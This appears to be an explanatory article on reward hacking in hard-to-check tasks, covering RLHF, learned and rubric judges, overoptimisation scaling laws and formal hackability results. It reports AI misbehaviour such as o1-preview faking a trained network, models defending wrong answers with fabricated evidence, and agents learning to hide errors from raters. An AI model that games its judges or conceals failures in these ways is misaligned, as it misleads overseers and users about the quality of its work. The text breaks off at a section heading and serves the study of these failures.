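# Reward hacking without a ground-truth verifier: how AI training can favour outputs that look right over outputs that are right

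## What stands in for truth when no one can check the answer

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises its training score without doing the task any better, or while doing it worse. The familiar cases come from programming, where a model that should repair software may instead rewrite the tests so that the broken version passes. A less obvious kind occurs on tasks that have no tests. When a language model writes a research plan, a medical explanation or an essay, its training score comes from a person's opinion of the text, or from a machine's estimate of that opinion, and training can raise that score without improving the text.

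How easily reward hacking happens depends largely on the task. Some tasks have a ground-truth verifier, a procedure that reliably separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. A sum can be checked with a calculator, and a proof can be checked with a formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. A literature review has no comparable check. To judge one, a reader has to know the papers it covers and the ones it leaves out, which takes nearly as much work as writing the review. Medical advice is hard to check for a different reason, since a patient may recover despite bad advice or decline despite good advice. Both are hard-to-check tasks, meaning that no ground-truth verifier exists for them or that checking the output takes about as much work as producing it.

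*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mathematics and coding, where a final answer or a test suite settles correctness, from open-ended questions in medicine and science, where quality depends on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a test suite with too few tests can pass wrong programs, and parts of a literature review are easy to check, such as whether a cited paper exists. Some parts of true quality, meaning what the people who set the task want from the output whether or not anyone can measure it, can usually be checked, but a large part cannot.

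### The training loop and its judges

A language model first learns to predict text. Reward hacking arises in a later stage, reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle. The policy (the model being trained) receives a prompt and writes several answers, and a judge scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of repetitions, even a slight preference in the judge's scoring can become a consistent tendency in the policy's answers.

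During training, the policy learns only from the score it receives, called the proxy reward, and not from the true quality of its output. If the task is a sum, a verifier can assign the score, so the proxy closely matches true quality. Developers have to find a substitute for the verifier when a task is hard to check.

The obvious one is a human rater, but reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this with a second neural network that learned to predict the rater. Their policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The second network, now usually known as a reward model, assigned each clip a score r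 and turned the scores of two clips into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that the rater is equally likely to pick either. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The policy is then trained to score well on the reward model while the raters continue to compare new clips. To teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, a person made about 900 comparisons in under an hour, while the policy gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. When applied to text, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

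Developers can also use an existing language model, called an LLM judge, to score or compare outputs instead of collecting human comparisons. They often give the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt. In the scheme that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for telling the patient when to seek help, and 2 for avoiding a penalty, which applies if the answer recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease. An answer that names the interaction and avoids the penalty but doesn't say when to seek help scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. Developers can see exactly what a rubric rewards, which they can't do with a reward model. The score is still a proxy, and a wrong sentence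 that no criterion covers does not lower it.

Some substitutes for truth are also built on others. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between what the developers want, what a human with limited time approves, and what an automatic score predicts that human would approve. People in a hurry miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic (telling readers what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy). The reward model that produces the automatic score imitates these people's choices, so it picks up the same weaknesses and adds errors of its own.

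### What counts as reward hacking

The general idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, mentions universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective. The rejection rate may have been informative about a university until universities began to manage it.

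In AI training, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while true quality falls or stays flat. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. The choice of definition affects how many cases are counted, because in several experiments on hard-to-check work the true measure levels off while the proxy keeps rising. Under the strict definition, these plateaus don't count as failures, even though developers want real improvement and get only the appearance of it.

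A second source of confusion is that people also use "reward hacking" for cheating on an explicit test. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post of March 2026, separates exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task that someone has just described to it. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o1-preview had to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, the model copied an existing network and added random noise so that the result resembled a freshly trained one. Such behaviour may come from a faulty reward in training, but it may also have other causes, such as persistence learned on sound tasks. Sycophancy, meanwhile, can arise from a faulty reward without any explicit test. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the faulty-reward case, which is the one that matters for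 hard-to-check work.

Nobody can diagnose reward hacking from a single bad answer. Suppose a model summarising the evidence on a drug reports that a trial found a benefit, when no trial did. The model may have misread a table of results, which is a mistake from lack of ability. It may have invented a plausible trial name, journal and percentage, which is a hallucination. Or it may have had the correct result available, in some usable sense, and asserted the opposite, which is a lie. Establishing that it lied requires evidence about what the model had worked out. Calling the answer reward hacking is a claim about the model's history, namely that it now reports benefits more often, or more firmly, because raters approved of such answers in training.

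These descriptions can overlap. An invented trial that raters liked is both a hallucination and a result of what the judge rewarded. Wen and colleagues found that language models did something similar after RLHF, defending wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence.

Comparing the same model before and after training helps identify reward hacking, because bad outputs that pass the verifier can be present without it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with runs in which the model produced some of these outputs from the start. When their starting share was 10%, training raised both acceptance and correctness over the whole period observed. When it was 50%, acceptance rose while correctness fell, so only this run showed reward hacking.

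### The robot hand and the forecast

The standard example of fooling a learned reward comes from the project that made such rewards practical. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post accompanying the research, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object to the evaluators comparing clips. Evaluators preferred clips in which the hand seemed to close on the object, and training made such clips more common, which does not require the robot to have any notion of an audience. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

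Adding the white lines was an easy repair because anyone who looked at the scene properly could see the fault. OpenAI acknowledged that, in general, the algorithm could perform only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. A person who asks for a summary of a field she does not know has no similar way to make the errors visible.

In the 2019 LessWrong post *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano extended the problem of optimising proxies from a single AI system to society at large. He contrasted goals that are easy to measure with the goals people actually hold: persuading me versus helping me work out what is true, or reducing my feeling of uncertainty versus increasing my knowledge. Trial and error works on anything that can be measured quickly. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try a hundred messages and keep whichever ones work. If I want to help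 Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, I have no quick way to tell which message succeeded. Because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, Christiano expected it to widen the advantage that measurable goals already have. He expected people to patch the proxies for a while, until the systems grew too complicated for human reasoning to fix.

That essay is an argument about the future and contains no experiment. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the gradual decline it describes could last. He thought that if AI systems were fairly well aligned with human wishes, people would use them to build better ones and largely undo problems such as click-maximising manipulation. If people had lost the power to do that, he thought they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano's own median expectation was that people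 would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Researchers can test the essay's narrower claim, that optimisation favours making people feel informed over informing them, on existing models without settling that dispute.

### How anyone can know that the work is hollow

Reward hacking is hard to test for when nobody can check the answers, because nobody can show that they are bad. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that most of the publicly shared examples come from programming. It suggests either that models had received more reinforcement learning in programming than in almost any other field, or that they were also hacking elsewhere and nobody had discussed it much. Counting published examples will not show which explanation is right. Researchers have found four ways to test for reward hacking in these cases, all of which rely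 on a check that the original judge did not have.

Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers and hid the answers from the judges. In the first task, 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and they could see a model's argument for one of the answers. In the second, ten students had ten minutes each to decide whether a program worked. The researchers knew the correct option in the first task and had about 34 tests per problem in the second. After RLHF, human approval of the models' outputs rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

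This is the cleanest of the designs because it lets researchers calculate a false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge approves, and compare the model before and after training. But a task with an answer key is not really hard to check, and the researchers made it hard by imposing a time limit. An unhurried specialist reading a research plan is plausibly in the same position as a freelancer with three minutes to check a long passage, but this is an inference. The answer key for the reading task also came from people, three to five readers without a time limit, so it depends on the assumption that more time gives truer verdicts.

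**Using a stronger judge.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a purely synthetic experiment that treats the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. Because gold scores cost almost nothing, they could track both the smaller models' scores and the gold scores throughout training, which would be too expensive with paid human raters. The gold score rose at first and later declined. But the gold model is an imperfect imitation of human raters, and any output it wrongly scores highly counts as good in the experiment.

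Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as reference judges, none of which were used to train the policy. To be conservative, they counted a point as wrongly awarded only when all three rejected it. They describe the panel as a stronger reference but explicitly do not treat it as ground truth, although its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. If the training judge's approval rises and the panel's does not, the policy has very probably learned something specific to the training judge. Agreement between the training judge and the panel is weaker evidence that the policy has improved, because the three large language models may share preferences. Judges' verdicts also depend on what they are asked. In one comparison, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without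 the rubric preferred the version from before this training.

Some outputs can be checked later by acting on them. For example, researchers can test whether an idea works by carrying it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used research ideas written by human experts and by a language model, which reviewers had already rated on paper. The ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and writing up the results. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale, effectiveness scores fell from the ratings on paper by 1.88 points for the model's ideas and 0.05 points for the human experts' ideas.

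Outcomes are the most persuasive check where they are available, because a failed experiment is hard to dispute. But they come slowly, and 43 projects is a small sample. The model's ideas ended up with lower average scores than the human ones, but that difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. Only the larger drop in the model's scores was significant. The outcomes were also judged by another set of human reviewers, who had more information than the first set but no answer key. The study shows that the first ratings were too favourable to the model's ideas, but not whether training against such ratings contributed to this, because it compares ideas from two sources rather than one model before and after training. For an essay, or for most advice, no later event would settle whether a rating was right.

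The remaining option is to have people who know the subject redo the judge's work slowly. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators who spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment of translated text found 4.66 errors per segment. Annotators in an existing evaluation campaign had spent 34 seconds on a segment and found 0.65. One reader may therefore find several errors in a translation that looks nearly clean to another.

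The gain cannot be attributed to time alone, because the slower annotators also had to meet stricter requirements and followed a different procedure. A third group, made up of better-qualified people using nearly the same procedure as the campaign, took 2.46 minutes and found 3.34 errors. Most of the gain therefore appeared without the slowest method, but the study cannot separate the effect of these annotators' knowledge from that of the time they chose to take. This kind of evidence is available for tasks with no answer key and no later outcome, so much of what is known about essays and explanations rests on it. It shows how much the quick annotators missed, but not how much the slow ones also missed, or how many of the 4.66 errors another expert would have considered matters of taste.

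## How optimisation amplifies a judge's mistakes

A judge that makes small, unbiased mistakes overrates some answers and underrates others, and over a large batch the mistakes cancel out. They stop cancelling when someone uses the scores to choose between answers, because an overrated answer is more likely to win than an underrated one of the same quality.

### Choosing the highest score

The simplest case involves no learning. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A model writes 100 answers to one prompt, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. On average, the winner scores about 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that average, about 1.77. If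 the developer could select on quality itself, the winner's average quality would be about 2.51.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality when selecting on quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With each row, the judge overrates the winner by more, but the winner also gets better. When the judge is noisier, quality accounts for less of a high score. Gao and colleagues derive that quality's share of the score equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If errors spread twice as widely as quality, their variance is four times as large, and the best of 100 answers scores 5.61 but has a quality of 1.12, which is still better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues point out that if these are the only errors,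 true quality must always rise with the score, so any decline needs another explanation.

A judge's errors may usually be small but very occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors with heavy-tailed ones, whose chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of that size. Suppose an answer scores 20, which is the sum of its quality and the judge's error. If both follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, the most likely combination is a quality of 10 and an error of 10. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a quality of 10 is still almost impossible but an error of 20 is merely unusual, so the answer is probably of ordinary quality and greatly overrated.

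Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of answers above a score threshold falls back towards that of unselected answers as the threshold rises. This happens because the highest scores then come from large errors rather than high quality. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the threshold grows indefinitely.

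Heavy tails also weaken the common safeguard of keeping the trained policy close to the model it started as. Developers usually measure the distance with KL divergence, in units called nats. Choosing the best of 100 answers moves a policy by about 3.6 nats. Suppose the chance that the judge overrates an answer by more than x is 1/x³, so that it overrates one answer in a billion by more than 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15 while moving only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces an answer overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 answers gains just as much while moving only 0.0003 nats. However tight the limit, some policy within it can score arbitrarily high without being any more useful.

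Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such errors in the two reward models they examined, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a chat model looked roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. They also searched directly for text that it overrated. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. But two models are a small sample, and the reassuring theorems for light tails assume that error is independent of quality, which they think is false in practice. For example, a judge that overrates confident answers makes most of its errors on those answers.

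A reward with fixed limits, such as a yes or no, caps how large any single error can be, but the policy can still repeat a modest error thousands of times.

### From choosing to learning

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. In training, the chosen outputs alter what the model produces next, so a mistake in one round affects which outputs the judge sees in the following round. A simple rule captures the effect: each type of output gains in proportion to its current share multiplied by its acceptance rate minus the average acceptance rate. Suppose a policy starts with this mixture:

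| Type of output | Share of outputs | Judge's acceptance rate | First change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 90% | +0.029 |
| Wrong but well presented | 45% | 50% | +0.081 |
| Visibly unfinished | 50% | 10% | −0.11 |

The average acceptance rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.32. Right answers exceed that average by 0.58 and polished wrong answers by 0.18. Polished wrong answers are nine times as common, though, so their first gain is nearly three times as large. The changes are in relative units because their actual size depends on how fast the model learns.

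This judge accepts right answers almost twice as often as polished wrong ones. But out of every 100 outputs it accepts 32, and only 4.5 of those are right, so most of the outputs that training reinforces are wrong.

If the policy can produce right answers at will, they eventually become the most common type. Their share grows at the fastest rate, and as it grows it raises the average acceptance rate, which any other type must exceed to gain share. With the rule applied continuously, polished wrong answers first climb from 45% to about 59% of outputs. Their share peaks when right answers reach 21% and the average acceptance rate reaches 50%, because a polished wrong answer then does no better than average. It then falls, and right answers overtake polished wrong ones when each has about 47%. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have a model that was right four times as often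 as before, but that also gave convincing wrong answers more often.

On many hard-to-check tasks, the policy can't produce right answers at will. Perhaps the 5% it gets right are questions it could already answer. Training can make it write complete paragraphs with headings and a firm conclusion, but that won't supply a missing fact about a drug. On the other 95% of questions, it can only give polished wrong answers or visibly unfinished ones, and the judge accepts the polished ones more often. Acceptance rises from 32% to 52% while correctness stays at 5%. Readers also lose the visibly unfinished answers, whose appearance warned them that something was missing.

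Most real cases probably lie between these two, partly because a model doesn't store its output types separately. An update that makes one kind of answer more likely also changes others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a theoretical study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training on automatic checks), identifies two pressures on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One comes from rewarding wrong answers, and it strengthens as their share grows. The other, which the study calls leakage, comes from rewarding right answers. If right answers are also well presented, training on them teaches presentation, which can carry over to wrong answers. Leakage can also push the share of wrong answers down, and if this effect is strong enough, the share doesn't grow.

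Training can increase the share of outputs the judge accepts while reducing the share that are both accepted and correct. This happens when the error rate among accepted answers rises enough to outweigh the gain in acceptance. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 50% of outputs, while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 25% to 50%. The reward curve shows only the ten-point rise in acceptance, although accepted correct answers fall from 30% of all outputs to 25%.

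The same study proves that a complete log of training would not reveal the problem either. The log contains the prompts, outputs, verdicts and every parameter of the model, and all of it would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, because correctness never influenced it. This result is close to a tautology, but it does mean that the shape of a training curve cannot expose reward hacking by itself.

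### Why no ordinary proxy is completely safe

Instead of watching for bad proxies, developers might look for one that never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse and colleagues examined whether such a proxy can exist. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If J1 and J2 are a policy's average returns under the two functions, then the pair is hackable when some policies π and π′ satisfy

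J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, meaning that it never reverses the owner's preference between any two of the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen. Small changes in what the owner wants can make an unhackable proxy hackable. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the proxy wrongly gives a higher score for cleaning the other two rooms than for cleaning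 the kitchen.

The safe cases disappear once policies can act at random, as language models do when they sample words. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. On average, it earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

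Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies that can randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is simplest for policies that can remember what they have done. If two rewards never conflict, they share a best policy and a worst one, and a robot can mix these by choosing one of them at random at the start. Any other policy has the same true value as some mixture, and the same proxy value as some mixture. If those two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, which is a conflict. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

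For hard-to-check work, this means that reward hacking is possible with any useful proxy short of a perfect ranking, but not that training will lead to it. The definition counts a proxy as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, however strange those policies are. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness weakens the practical conclusion, and they leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

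### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of limited optimisation come from the experiment in which Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's score as the truth. Using GPT-3-era models, they optimised against smaller imitations of it, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the true score R, measured relative to the start:

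Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. Under the best-of-n formula, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, true quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

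Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't describe the first moments of training, because its slope is infinite at the start.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the true score began to fall later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy performed better at the start and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL figure from one method is of little use for judging the other.

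Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The researchers had seen policies produce very long answers where people wanted short ones. In the selection example, errors had the same distribution however hard the developer searched, but here searching harder leads to answers where the reward model's errors are larger.

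*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's outputs as a stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, so the rise and fall in quality appears even without a separate reward model. The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't establish that this formula is the right one.

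*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied what Gao and colleagues had not found, a clear account of how the amount of comparison data matters. In its model, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about it only through comparisons. The gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of known answers that suit a given prompt. For the best of 100 answers, the limit from K alone is 2.69, a little above the 2.51 that perfect selection achieved in the earlier table. The limit from M grows very slowly. Once comparisons are the bottleneck, squaring their number, say from a thousand to a million, raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

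In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model of 70 billion parameters, the best true quality did grow roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest imitation, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, but much faster growth fitted badly. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. These experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. They suggest that collecting more comparisons delays the decline, but that each further delay requires a much larger increase in comparisons.

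Both later studies also treat a model's preference as the truth. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they couldn't capture the further error that arises when labellers choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes the rater has sound judgement but lacks information. Users who rate a chatbot's answer, for example, usually haven't seen the web pages that the chatbot read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in such cases. In their model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and favours whichever piece of work seems more valuable under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, training finds the policy that looks best to this rater, which may not be the best policy.

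Lang and colleagues describe an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the log blank. A blank log could also mean that the agent never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, no attempt 0, a failure with visible errors −5, and a failure with hidden errors −6 because it is harder to repair. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 2.5 on average when the agent leaves errors visible and 2 when it hides them.

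The rater, however, sees a blank log and thinks there is only a 20% chance that it conceals a failure. She values the blank log at −1.2, so the agent that hides errors looks worth 4.4 to her. Training therefore favours hiding, and would do so for any rater who put that chance below 83%, so even a sensible rater can reward concealment.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, and they define it without reference to intentions. They measure how much the rater overestimates each piece of work and, separately, how much she underestimates it. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it produces more overestimation on average than the best policy and also looks better to the rater.

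Their other failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy leads the rater to underestimate the agent's work less than the best policy would, but has lower true value. They compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. Describing the work in detail for the whole hour would give the adviser a more accurate picture but waste most of the meeting. In their software example, a successful installation prints no message by default, so a sceptical rater assumes the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to print long logs, even though the rater would rather not read them.

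If the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimation, minus its average underestimation. A policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less must therefore have either more overestimation, which is inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

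The software examples also served as experiments, with simulated raters and a handful of possible actions. The agents switched behaviour at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted. This confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about real raters, whose beliefs nobody has written down as probabilities. Lang and colleagues also note that it is optimistic to assume raters choose sensibly given their beliefs.

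### Which mistake a policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy in training won't exploit all of them. The earlier example suggests that this is because training reinforces only the types of output the policy already produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using maths problems with known answers. Seven language models served as judges across 36 training runs, while an answer checker recorded which answers were correct but gave the policy no feedback. The judges were known to accept some worthless responses, such as empty symbols or a bare claim to have solved the problem.

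Before each run, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless response and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. In a batch of 256 answers, a kind that makes up 4% of outputs and is accepted half the time receives about five undeserved rewards.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The first flaw the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false acceptance rate in only six. In five runs it was neither the most common flaw nor the one the judge accepted most often. In six further runs, designed so that the two factors favoured different flaws, the first flaw exploited again had the highest exposure every time.

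A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was more easily fooled by the responses the policy was producing.

All the exploitation took place on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem. The judges that the researchers found vulnerable accepted about a fifth of early answers on hard problems, so an accepted fake scored well above the average there. They accepted nearly two thirds on easy problems, and the same fake received about 2.6 times as much credit per reward on hard problems as on easy ones. Many kinds of fake were accepted less often than the average answer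 on easy problems, so training discouraged them. This matches the rule in the worked example, and a score based on acceptance minus the average separated exploited flaws from unexploited ones slightly better than exposure did.

A policy doesn't always keep exploiting the same flaw in the judge. Once nearly all its responses exploit one flaw, the average acceptance rate approaches the rate for those responses, and only a response that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In several runs, such a response later took over. Fixing the first flaw that appears may therefore leave another to emerge. When the researchers blocked the leading flaw in two of their runs, the policy exploited a different one 10 or 20 steps later.

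Lyu and colleagues used a single small policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which almost never produced the worthless responses unprompted. They therefore first trained it on examples of them, which made up about a quarter of the training data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six further runs. Without this preparation, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. By contrast, language models produce polished but mistaken paragraphs without any preparation. If the same rule applies to essays and explanations, common flaws that fool a judge half the time would matter more than rare ones that always fool it, but the study did not test such work.

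### Mistakes that do little harm

Some errors barely affect training. If the judge in the worked example became stricter and accepted every type of output 10 percentage points less often, the average acceptance rate would also fall by 10 points, so each type's share would change by the same amount as with the original judge. Random mistakes are also fairly mild. A judge that reversed 15% of its verdicts at random would accept the three types 78%, 50% and 22% of the time. This keeps their order but makes the differences 30% smaller, so training slows down without changing direction.

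In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested such differences on a task where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A program decides whether to allow a software agent's request, and a language model explains the decision by naming the features of the request that caused it. The researchers knew which features mattered because they could enumerate all 124,416 possible requests. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against judges with different defects and measured the true accuracy of its explanations, which was 0.731 before this training.

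| Judge's defect | True score after training, per run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One of the program's rules is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| A language model reads the explanations | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards only the correct decision | 0.714 |
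| Rewards finding the true causes, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| Rewards naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The judge with a missing rule gave scores far below the true ones, yet training against it worked about as well as training against the perfect judge. It still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. The last two judges in the table overrated explanations that listed irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In a typical example from late in training, it named eight features when three had settled the decision. Its explanations didn't get longer overall, so a limit on length wouldn't have prevented this.

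Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge preferred the worse of two explanations. The judge that rewarded naming enough features did so 21% of the time, compared with 3% for the judge that confused similar features. For the same amount of misranking, judges that overrated explanations did more damage than judges that underrated them, apparently because the policy can learn to produce faults that a judge overrates, whereas underrating good explanations mainly wastes effort.

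A second implementation, which partly used another model, reproduced this pattern with a smaller effect. In ten further runs, the judge that rewarded naming enough features always did some harm, and in seven the harm clearly exceeded the noise. The loss relative to a perfect judge was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The encouraging result for the language model judge comes from one run.

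Arunkumar and colleagues summarise other findings from 2026 that also separate random errors from systematic ones. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerated random errors in up to 15% of verdicts on final answers. Egashira and colleagues introduced systematic errors in arithmetic, and the effects ranged from a delay in training to its collapse. The overall error rate didn't predict which effect occurred. Mitsuhashi and colleagues studied random errors on school maths problems and found that rejecting right answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones. This is compatible with the finding about overrating, because accepting wrong answers at random gives the policy no particular fault to learn.

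Preserving the ranking is also harder than it sounds. The judge in the worked example ranks right answers first, but this makes no difference on questions that the policy can't answer. On those questions, all that matters is how the judge ranks a polished wrong answer against a visibly unfinished one. It ranks the polished answer higher, while many readers would prefer the unfinished one. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring misranking before training begins, which requires pairs of outputs whose true order somebody already knows. A computer could supply that order for access decisions, but people have to supply it for an essay or a medical explanation.

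## Human raters who cannot check the answer

RLHF often relies on paid raters who cannot tell which of two answers is better. They may lack the expertise or the time, but they have to choose anyway. Researchers have studied what influences these choices and what happens to a model trained on them.

### Assertive answers and long ones

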